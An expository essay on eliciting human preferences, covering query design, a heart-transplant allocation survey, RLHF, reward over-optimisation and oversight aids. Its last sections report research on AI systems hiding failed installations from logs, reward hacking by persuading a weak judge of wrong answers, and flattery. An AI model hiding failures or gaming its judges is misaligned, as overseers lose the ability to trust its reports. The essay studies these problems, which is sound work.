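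These figures also assume that the respondent never makes a mistake. A common way to sort is to compare each new outcome with the middle outcome in the list so far, then with the middle outcome in the half where it belongs, and so on. If an outcome should rank 10th out of 512 but the respondent misclicks on the first comparison, it will end up around 256th, because all the later comparisons are with outcomes in the wrong half. If she makes a mistake once in 20 answers, she will make more than 400 mistakes while sorting 1,000 outcomes.

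No list of outcomes is complete. If the hospital describes results by six measures and rounds each to one of ten levels, there are a million combinations, and sorting them takes at least 18 million comparisons. Six measures also leave out almost everything about a complete future. The best outcome may be missing from the list because nobody has thought of it.

### What structure saves

The hospital can skip many queries by assuming that people prefer a plan that is better on one measure and no worse on the others. But *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this assumption alone, the number of queries needed to find the best outcome for two people can grow exponentially with the number of measures.

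Of the million combinations, 55,252 have levels that add up to the same middle total. In any pair of these, each combination is better than the other on at least one measure, so the assumption doesn't rank them. If a single respondent preferred one of them and was indifferent among the rest, only a query that included her favourite would reveal it, and finding it could take more than 27,000 queries. Real preferences are surely less arbitrary, but the hospital has to assume something about them to rule such cases out.

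The usual assumption is that utility is a weighted sum of the measures, although some priorities do not fit this form, such as spreading deaths fairly between districts. Suppose the hospital uses two measures, deaths and the longest wait. It gives 0 points for 60 deaths and 1 point for 20, and 0 points for a ten-year wait and 1 point for two years. Ten fewer deaths and a wait two years shorter are then each worth a quarter of a point on their own measure. The respondent's weights add up to 1, so her possible weights on deaths form a line from 0 (only waits matter) to 1 (only deaths matter). Each query corresponds to a point on the line, and her answer rules out all the weights on one side of it.

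| Query | Her choice | Weight on deaths that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 deaths and six years, or 40 deaths and four years | 30 deaths | 0.5 to 1 |
| 35 deaths and seven years, or 40 deaths and four years | 40 deaths | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 34 deaths and six years, or 40 deaths and four years | 34 deaths | 0.625 to 0.75 |

After three answers, only an eighth of the line is left. She thinks preventing one death justifies lengthening the longest wait by somewhere between four and seven months. The hospital can now predict her choice between many plans she has never seen. For example, she will accept three more years of waiting to prevent 15 deaths, because that is only about two and a half months per death. The hospital cannot yet predict whether she would accept one more year to prevent two deaths, at six months per death, so this would be a good next query.

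With three measures, the possible weights form a triangle instead of a line. Each corner stands for caring about only one measure, and each query divides the triangle with a straight line. Further measures add dimensions, but every answer still cuts off part of the space. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) describes a method that halves the space along one dimension at a time. For six measures and an error of at most 0.05 in the weights, it needs about 25 queries if every answer is correct. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number of queries any method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of measures, and also rises with the precision required. The increase with precision is slow, because one more halving along each dimension doubles the estimate's precision.

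### Choosing the next query

These savings depend on choosing the right queries. If the hospital picked the trade-offs in the two-measure example at random, it would need about 200 answers on average to narrow the weight to a hundredth of the line. It needs only seven if each query halves the part of the line that remains. Choosing each query based on the earlier answers is called active learning or active selection.

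Some sets of queries are less informative than random ones. Suppose every pair contains one plan with both fewer deaths and shorter waits. Everyone who cares about either measure will choose that plan, so the hospital would learn nothing about the weights from error-free answers, however many it collected. Ge and colleagues use a case like this to show that a researcher who cannot choose the pairs may never recover the weights. A model fitted to such answers would still perfectly predict answers about new pairs of the same kind, so the researcher might not notice the problem until the hospital had to choose between fewer deaths and shorter waits.

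The drawback of halving is that the questions quickly become difficult. As the range narrows, the hospital asks about trade-offs closer and closer to the respondent's own exchange rate, where people waver most. A single wrong answer can rule out the part of the range that contains her true weight, and later questions will never return to it.

Ge and colleagues repeat each query and take the majority answer, which works well against occasional slips. But on a close call, where she answers correctly only 55% of the time, the hospital would need about 270 repetitions to be 95% sure that the majority answer was right. That is too many to ask of anyone, and if she remembered her last answer, she would probably repeat it. A Bayesian method is more practical because it makes a weight less probable when an answer counts against it, rather than ruling the weight out, so later answers can correct an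 early mistake.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested under what conditions active selection still helps if people are less orderly than the theory assumes. They simulated respondents who answered up to 50 queries about options with three to 15 features, and compared two active methods with random queries. One active method chose the query whose answer its current model predicted with the least confidence. The other, a Bayesian method, chose the query with the highest expected information.

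Both active methods did better than random queries when the respondent's preferences stayed the same. When she changed her mind partway through, the Bayesian method usually recovered within 10 to 20 queries if there were five features. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods often did no better than random queries for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen queries based on her old answers, so they had concentrated on trade-offs that no longer mattered to her.

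The Bayesian method's advantage also depended on the kind of noise. It persisted even when errors were frequent if a respondent had fixed weights and erred mainly on close calls, but it nearly vanished if her weights varied from one query to the next. It also shrank when the model was badly wrong, for example when respondents followed if-then rules or relied on facts the model did not include.

These respondents were simulated, so the study cannot show which problems are common in real surveys. But there is reason for caution, because in the repeated kidney surveys many people's answers, and the models fitted to them, changed between sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving older answers less weight, though this helps only if the researcher knows that people are changing their minds. As a simple precaution, mixing some random queries in with the selected ones would take little extra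 effort and would show whether the model also predicts answers to queries it did not select.

The evidence from training language models conflicts. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection gave almost no advantage over random pairs for models of up to seven billion parameters, and each round took about 20 times as long, though it did prevent one small model from losing much of its general ability. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data. The first study's baseline was random pairs of answers freshly generated by the model in training, which may already be informative, while the second study's was fixed methods of building a dataset. Both teams favoured pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, the opposite of the close calls that help to measure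 a person's weights. AI judges made the comparisons in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, so its results reveal little about how to question people.

### A survey about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues questioned people and used the answers to design an allocation policy. The United States currently sorts adult candidates for a donor heart into 68 tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance, then ranks them by waiting time within each tier. Transplant authorities are considering a scoring system like the one they already use for lungs, which adds up weighted facts about each patient. To set the weights, the authorities ask people which of two facts, such as blood type or distance, should count for more if all else is equal.

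Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends. Someone who wants fewer deaths may have no idea how much weight distance should get to achieve that. They therefore asked about the results of the whole system, described by six measures:

- the average years of life gained per donor heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive their first year on the list
- the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year
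- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons
- the average distance a heart travels

In one query, the second option had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and slightly more years gained per heart than the first. But it had 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from distressed communities. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call", and could explain their choice.

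A program selected the queries in two phases. The first phase lasted up to 30 queries. For each one, the program found a central point among the weights that were still possible, then made up two outcomes that a person with exactly those weights would find equally good. Either answer would then rule out the weights on one side of that point. This method usually works quickly, but it can stall before the estimate is precise enough.

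The second phase guarantees a result if the answers are correct. The program starts with millions of made-up outcomes, scaled so that a person's favourite has the same proportions as her weights, so finding her favourite reveals the weights. The program draws a small random sample, asks her to sort it through pairwise comparisons, and uses that order to eliminate other outcomes that cannot be her favourite. On average, each round eliminates at least half of those that remain. The answers from the first phase allow the program to eliminate more without asking more questions.

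In simulations with six measures, 250 random queries were not enough to reach the target precision. The first phase alone took up to about 50 queries, and the second alone took more than 100 when the target was strict. The combined method took fewer than either phase alone and about as many as Ge and colleagues' method. It was also more accurate than their method when the answers contained errors, which was a major reason for using it with people.

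Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, answering between 17 and 74 queries each, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 people gave up after an average of eight queries, and Zilberstein and colleagues excluded them. More than half of those who finished had a doctorate, and 15 of the 26 lived in the north-eastern United States. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that the number of respondents is similar to the number of large transplant centres in the country, but this does not make the sample representative of doctors, patients or the public. The completed surveys show that about 40 queries are feasible for motivated and highly educated people, while the dropouts suggest that the survey may be too demanding for many others.

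On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. The other weights were 0.12 for the transplant rate within a year, 0.10 for hard-to-match patients, 0.09 for patients from distressed communities and 0.04 for distance. Individuals differed a lot. The standard deviation for waiting-list survival was 0.20, so some participants cared about it very little while others cared about it more than any other factor.

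### Checking the weights

Each participant then answered ten more queries, chosen at random. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% without the few that were "too close to call". This is better than guessing. No model could have predicted every answer if these participants wavered as much as those in the kidney surveys.

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether language models could do better by reading people's explanations. For the 13 participants who had explained at least one answer, the weighted sum correctly predicted 82.3% of the check answers. Three language models, given the participants' earlier answers and explanations, predicted between 64.6% and 73.1%. The best method that used a language model also showed it the fitted weights, and predicted 79.2%. With 130 check answers, the weighted sum beat that method by only four answers, and two of the three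 language models were small. The test is therefore decent evidence that a weighted sum is hard to beat with 40 answers per person, but not that people's preferences are weighted sums.

The weights are probably also less precise than intended. The target was an error of at most 0.05, which the program guarantees only if a participant's answers fit one set of weights to within 0.01 in utility. But 22.5% of the check answers contradicted the fitted weights by more than that, and 9% by more than 0.1. Either some participants answered less consistently than the guarantee requires, or a weighted sum does not describe how they choose. In simulations with deviations of up to 0.1, the weights could be off by nearly 0.35, seven times the target.

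### What the score of 0.95 means

Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to design an allocation policy. A program first calculated the best possible allocation for January to March 2019, using data on all the donors and patients who would appear in that period. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without data on future arrivals. They tested the policy in a simulator that replays real records from April to December 2019, and compared it with the current policy and with a "greedy" one that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life.

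| | Current policy | Greedy policy | Optimised policy | Best possible in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
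| Average miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility by the survey's weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The last two rows give each policy's score under the survey weights. Only the optimised policy was designed to maximise that score, so it unsurprisingly scores highest of the three that cannot see the future. If the weights were wrong, the same procedure could still produce a policy that scored close to 1 under them. The score of 0.95 shows that the optimisation works well, but not that the policy matches what people value.

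The comparison with current practice also depends little on the survey. The greedy policy does not use the survey, yet it achieves about nine-tenths of the improvement. The optimised policy is better than the current one on every measure except distance, and years of life gained account for almost all of the difference between them. Almost any weights that value years of life much more than miles would therefore favour the optimised policy. The case against the current policy is stronger because it does not depend on the exact views of 26 people, but the comparison is also a weak test of whether the survey measured those views correctly.

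The years of life are predictions, because most of the simulated transplants never happened and the simulator has to estimate how long each patient would live with and without one. The policies also choose patients by these predictions, so model exploitation could make the actual improvement considerably smaller than the simulated rise from 4.53 to 10.10. Replaying old records also cannot show whether doctors would treat or list patients differently under new rules.

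Participants did not choose the six measures either. Zilberstein and colleagues selected them with clinical experts, so the survey could not reveal that people also care about other things, such as patients' quality of life after surgery. The made-up outcomes covered a much wider range than those of the simulated policies. In the example query, survival on the waiting list was 53.5% under one option and 67.4% under the other, while all four policies in the table are within 0.3 percentage points of each other. Asking about such a wide range keeps the weights usable if better policies become possible, but participants may weigh large, hypothetical differences in survival differently from the small ones at stake.

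A more direct test would be to show people the results of two policies without naming them and ask which they prefer. The greedy and optimised policies would make the most informative pair, because the survey's weights matter most in choosing between them. Compared with the greedy policy, the optimised one yields about 0.1 fewer years of life per heart but raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from distressed communities and by 3.3 points for those who are hard to match. If patients, doctors and members of the public who had not taken the survey mostly preferred the optimised policy's results, the hospital would have much better evidence that the weights reflect what people want.

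## Training AI systems on human comparisons

The heart-transplant survey estimated weights for six measures that the researchers had chosen in advance. A developer who trains an AI system needs a score for anything the system might do, including behaviour that appears only after much practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore kept collecting comparisons while the system learned. Their method repeats four steps:

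1. The system plays a game or moves a simulated robot, following its current policy.
2. A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from this behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. She picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or answers that she cannot compare them.
3. The program fits a reward model to all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with each clip's total predicted reward as its score.
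4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more predicted reward. The system then behaves differently, which provides new clips to compare.

When a person rated two clips equally good, each clip got half a vote, and the program discarded pairs that people could not compare. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. They trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, though this made the results worse in some tasks. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.

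### What a few hours of answers achieved

Most of the tasks came with a true score, such as the points in a game. The researchers did not give the system this score during training, so they could use it to check what the system had learned from people's answers.

| Task | Queries | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Mostly contractors | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
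| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Substantial progress on most games, but not on Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900, in under an hour | The researchers | Repeated backflips, landing upright |

Contractors took three to five seconds per query. Five hours of their time cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day of computing cost about $25. By this estimate, cutting the number of queries much further would have saved little money.

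In the racing game Enduro, the system played better when trained on contractors' comparisons than on the game's true score. The game gives points for passing other cars, which an untrained system rarely does by chance. The contractors favoured any progress towards passing a car, so the system got useful guidance before it had earned a point.

On Qbert, a puzzle game, the system trained on human answers never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. In another test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong, a table-tennis game, but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. A program with access to the true score made these comparisons, so human error can't explain the failure. The reward model had learned only part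 of what mattered from the early clips, and it received no new comparisons to correct it when the system's play changed.

Several features of these tasks made the method easier to apply. A clip of one or two seconds usually shows what matters, such as whether a robot is upright. Qbert was one exception, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions another from the same project, a robot hand that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Failure was harmless, because a game can restart thousands of times. Each task had one goal, which the researchers could explain to contractors in a sentence or two. The researchers could also use the true score to find mistakes. The backflip had no true score, but anyone could see from the video whether the robot landed on its feet.

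The results of a kidney plan, by contrast, take years to appear, its failures kill people, its goals conflict, and nobody has a true score for it.

### From clips to answers

Language models are closer to the kidney plan in some of these respects. Gao and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow written instructions. The model first learned to imitate answers that people had written. It then wrote its own answers to a broad range of prompts, and people compared them. A reward model trained on these comparisons scored each new answer as a whole.

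In the games, people watched at least a second or two of the outcome. When they compare a chatbot's answers, they read two texts, and the outcome is what happens when somebody acts on one of them. The shopping study showed that a chatbot can earn a high rating for advice that the customer regrets once the product arrives. The model can easily write another answer, but nobody acts on the answers during training, so the data don't include their effects.

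The goal also became harder to explain. Lambert notes that the InstructGPT raters worked from pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. These aims can conflict, for instance when a truthful answer would help someone do harm. The reward model has to combine them into one number, along with tone, length and the rater's own taste, even where raters disagree.

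Human values have no objective score like the points in Pong, so a developer can check a trained model only by asking people again. This is expensive, and those people may miss the same problems that the original raters missed.

### Why more training can make a system worse

Without a true score, a developer may not notice when training starts to do harm. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. A language model trained on those scores can raise them by apologising more, even when no apology is needed. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality people wanted stalls or falls. This resembles exploiting a faulty simulator, except that the errors are in the predicted values instead of the predicted events.

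Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising against a learned reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's score.

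They optimised in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n. In best-of-n, the language model is left unchanged but writes n answers to each prompt, and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

To compare amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the system's answers had moved from those it gave at the start. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the optimised system gives, we take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, and then average over all its answers. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true score followed these formulas:

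Best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β ln d)

The starting score is 0. Roughly, α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

For best-of-n, the formula is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 for the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can also calculate how many answers correspond to each distance.

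| Answers per prompt (n) | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten, although the chosen answer gets a higher score from the small reward model. With reinforcement learning, the result peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which would be about 2.7 if α were 0.8 and β were 0.4.

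Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It still fitted, which is fairly strong evidence that the formula holds, at least for the models they used.

Random error alone would not produce this decline. Suppose the small reward model's score equals true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better in quality, because error accounts for the other point. Stronger selection still improves quality, but by half as much as it raises the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The researchers had seen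 trained systems produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true score and reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings.

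These experiments cover only part of the problem, because the large reward model's labels were correct by definition. Real raters can prefer an answer that only looks right, so a system that optimises against their judgements can exploit the raters' mistakes as well as the reward model's.

### Newer methods and larger models

In later work, quality still peaks and then declines, though the peak has moved. Direct methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model itself so that preferred answers become more likely than rejected ones. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

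Another approach is to keep collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a developer retrains the reward model after each of k equal stretches of training, and α and β stay the same, the highest attainable true score should be k times as high. They didn't expect this relationship to hold beyond some number of rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a larger model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but for most variants the gains shrank after the third. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every variant. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest choice, because policies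 carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. The gain grows roughly with the square root of either the allowed KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the limit set by the number of comparisons by only about 41%. The model also implies that developers should let a system move further from its starting point only as fast as this logarithm grows.

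Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The formula accounted for 95–99% of the variation in the peak score. A plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape is uncertain there. Under both formulas, returns diminish steeply. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that a language model had already written. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human raters or with systems that change during training.

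In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to compare short stories. Some models wrote out their reasoning before naming the better story, and others answered immediately. The researchers used a larger model trained on Reddit votes as the standard of quality. That model agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen.

The reasoning judges agreed with this standard more often when they compared existing stories. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing models, the judges that answered immediately led to higher peak quality in seven of eight settings. In a separate test, training with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better story-writing model than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories does not show how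 it will handle stories from a model trained to score well with that judge.

Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the writer. Larger writers reached higher peaks under reasoning judges but declined sooner. The largest writer peaked at about training step 130 and the next largest at about step 320, while the two smallest improved almost to the end of the 460-step run. Gao and colleagues had found that two policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting points. The findings may be compatible, since policies can move the same distance in different numbers of steps.

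The advantage of judges that answer immediately is less certain. The standard was itself a model that answers immediately, from the same family as these judges, so it may share their preferences. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare 80 pairs of stories by the two groups of writers, it chose the story by the writer trained with immediate judges 42 times, close to an even split.

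The highly rated stories were also repetitive. In one setting, 94% of them began with the same line. A reader comparing two stories may not mind this, especially if both begin that way, but someone reading a hundred would. Variety is a property of the whole set, like a fair division of deaths between districts, so comparisons of single pairs can easily miss it.

### Comparisons as a game

A developer can also drop the assumption that every answer has a score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a preference model that takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Unlike a model that gives each answer a single score, it can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

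If there is a cycle, no answer is best, so the system needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues define one through a game between two policies. Each produces an answer, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer that answer to its rival's. If P(π over π′) is the chance that people prefer policy π's answer to that of a rival π′, the aim is to find

the π that maximises the minimum of P(π over π′) across all rivals π′.

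A policy that achieves this is a Nash equilibrium of the game, and no rival can beat it more than half the time.

In the hospital's uneven cycle, nine of ten people preferred plan A to B, seven preferred B to C, and six preferred C to A. A has the highest Bradley–Terry score, so a system that maximises the score always picks A, and a rival that always picks C beats it six times out of ten. The solution of the game is to pick A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7. Every plan wins exactly half of its comparisons against this mixture. C gets the largest share because only B beats it, and a rival that picks B loses nine times out of ten when the system picks A.

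Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures better reflect a divided population. In their example, three groups of people have different preferences among three answers. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the score-based system always gives the same answer. If the first group grows to 35% and the others shrink equally, the system always gives a different answer. The game's solution gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases, and its probabilities shift by only a few percentage points.

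This seems reasonable for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times. It is harder to apply to a decision that a community makes once. If a hospital chose its kidney plan by lottery, it would still impose a single plan on everyone, and if the lottery picked B, 90% of people would prefer A.

The game also depends on how often people prefer an answer, but not on how strongly. Munos and colleagues point out that it can therefore lead to a different choice than the average score, even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose one system always gives answers that score 0, and another gives answers that score 10 in 40% of cases and −2 in the rest, for an average of 2.8. A developer who maximises the average score chooses the second system, although people would prefer the first one's answers 53% of the time. The average is the better guide if the scores measure strength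 of preference, but ordinary comparisons do not establish that they do.

In training, the language model writes one answer, and a blend of its current and starting versions writes another. The predicted probability that people prefer the first answer serves as the reward. Munos and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure reaches the equilibrium of a slightly modified game, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting version. They tested practical versions on text summarisation, with a language model as the judge. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of game to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

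The game does not prevent over-optimisation, because the preference model is also an estimate from a limited number of comparisons. If it overrates apologies, the equilibrium will contain too many of them. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most analyses assume the preferences are fixed and known, and cover only how quickly training reaches the equilibrium. But developers also have to find the pairs of answers on which the preference model is still wrong.

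### What developers still ask people

Developers now need people for fewer of these comparisons. When a program can check answers, it can also create the pairs. Lambert gives the example of pairing a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one. A developer can also ask a model to describe the ocean with and without the instruction to use only lowercase letters, then mark the answer that follows the instruction as preferred. In such narrow areas, these automatic pairs can work better than judgements of quality.

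Language models also supply comparisons. Munos and colleagues suggest starting a preference model on a language model's judgements and refining it with human judgements. Lambert lists the right balance between human and AI feedback among the field's open questions. That balance depends partly on how well AI judges agree with people.

This leaves human raters mainly with questions that have no correct answer, such as which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. Their answers are still expensive. A typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, according to Lambert, and developers throw away much of the first batches while they work out what to ask for.

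People also compare finished systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing a trained model on human judgements not used in its training, because a high score from the reward model is not enough. Human judgement is harder to automate here, since the reward model's scores can't reveal its own errors. Arena, a company that grew out of a public website where people vote on pairs of AI answers, now sells such tests to companies. Its annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell them.

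Outsiders cannot easily tell how much human comparisons shape any particular system. Developers publish general descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but they normally keep the detailed instructions to raters private. OpenAI published its instructions to raters for InstructGPT and later deleted them. Few developers release the comparisons either, and Lambert considers the link between these data and a model's behaviour largely unaudited. If a chatbot flatters its users, for example, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the instructions encouraged flattery, the raters liked it, or the training exploited an error in the reward model.

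## Outcomes that people cannot judge unaided

Clear instructions do not help a rater who cannot tell which of two outcomes is better. The results may take years to appear, as with a kidney plan. Judging them may require expertise, for instance to notice that a forecast assumes too few rejected transplants. Part of the outcome may also be hidden, as when a system does most of its work in the background and the rater reads only a summary. Hindsight simulation is one response to the delay, and a hospital can pay specialists to judge outcomes that require expertise. Hidden facts are harder to address because the rater may not know that anything is missing.

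### A log without errors

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system installs software and a person judges the result by reading a log. After installing a driver, the system can stop, try to install a second program and log any errors, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. If it discards them and the installation fails, the log looks exactly as if the system had stopped after the driver.

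The table uses the values from one of their tests. The driver is worth 1 point, the second program 10, and a failed installation −5. Hiding a failure subtracts another point. A rater who sees only the driver in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the system hid a failure.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
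| The system stopped after the driver | One success | 1 | −2 |
| The second installation failed and the system hid it | One success | −5 | −2 |
| The second installation failed and the log recorded it | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |

Her estimate of −2 is the average of 1 and −5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she prefers the hidden failure to the recorded one 88% of the time, but she would prefer it only 27% of the time if she could see everything. The reward model learns her estimates instead of the true values.

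Suppose the second installation works half the time. Recording errors is then worth 3.5 points on average, and discarding them 3. But the reward model predicts 4.5 for discarding them, so training produces a system that hides its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. With these values, it happens whenever the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below five in six.

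More suspicion can cause a different problem. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the system should stop after installing the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure gives that log −4.4, although its true value is 1. The reward model then scores an attempt that will probably fail above stopping, because the rater can see the failure. Lang and colleagues use the term "overjustification" for cases where a system does worse by the rater's own values in order to look less suspicious. They prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, any error that hidden facts introduce into the best learned policy involves at least one of these two problems.

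A researcher who knows what a rater believes about the parts of an outcome the rater cannot see can correct for those beliefs. In four tests with a simulated rater, ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. The correction can fail because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system discarded errors, so the rater's answers reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward function could therefore greatly overvalue success with discarded errors and still fit every answer.

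A hospital would also have to find out how much its raters trust the reports they compare. In monthly reports from a scheduling system, a month in which nobody recorded the complications looks the same as a month without any, and raters may differ in which they believe they are seeing.

### Splitting the judgement

One proposed aid is to split a judgement into parts that people can manage. One person could check the hospital's forecast of deaths, another whether kidneys would survive the planned journeys, and a third could compare the totals. AI models could do some of these tasks. Proposals of this kind include iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling.

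But errors can add up. If a verdict depends on ten parts and people judge each correctly 95% of the time, all ten will be correct only about 60% of the time. Somebody also has to judge how the parts fit together, which may be the hardest step. For example, nobody can tell from a single case whether deaths are divided fairly between districts.

There is little experimental evidence, and it is not encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two ways of helping people with questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One gave them help with subtasks, and the other showed them the model's two leading answers. When the model was right, people who saw its answers were 17 percentage points more accurate than unaided people and 25 points more accurate than people with subtask help. Subtask help therefore seems to have made people about eight points less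 accurate in these cases than no help.

When the model was wrong, neither kind of help was clearly better, and people who saw its answers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Showing people a model's answers thus helped mainly when the model was right, and in those cases the developer could have used its answer without asking anyone.

### Critics

An AI critic looks for faults the rater would miss. It might point out that a hospital plan's forecast leaves out deaths after surgery. But people may accept the critic's verdict instead of using its reasons. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with various kinds of AI help. When they saw the model's verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the claims the model had got wrong.

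Experts can miss a model's mistakes too. *EduPanel* (2026) had a panel of AI models rate teaching videos, planted errors among the ratings, and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often recognised a problem without changing their own rating.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the use of critics during training, with a weaker language model as the judge. One model both solved mathematics problems and criticised the solutions. The judge read each solution and critique and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

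Without a critic, the solver learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed almost half of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

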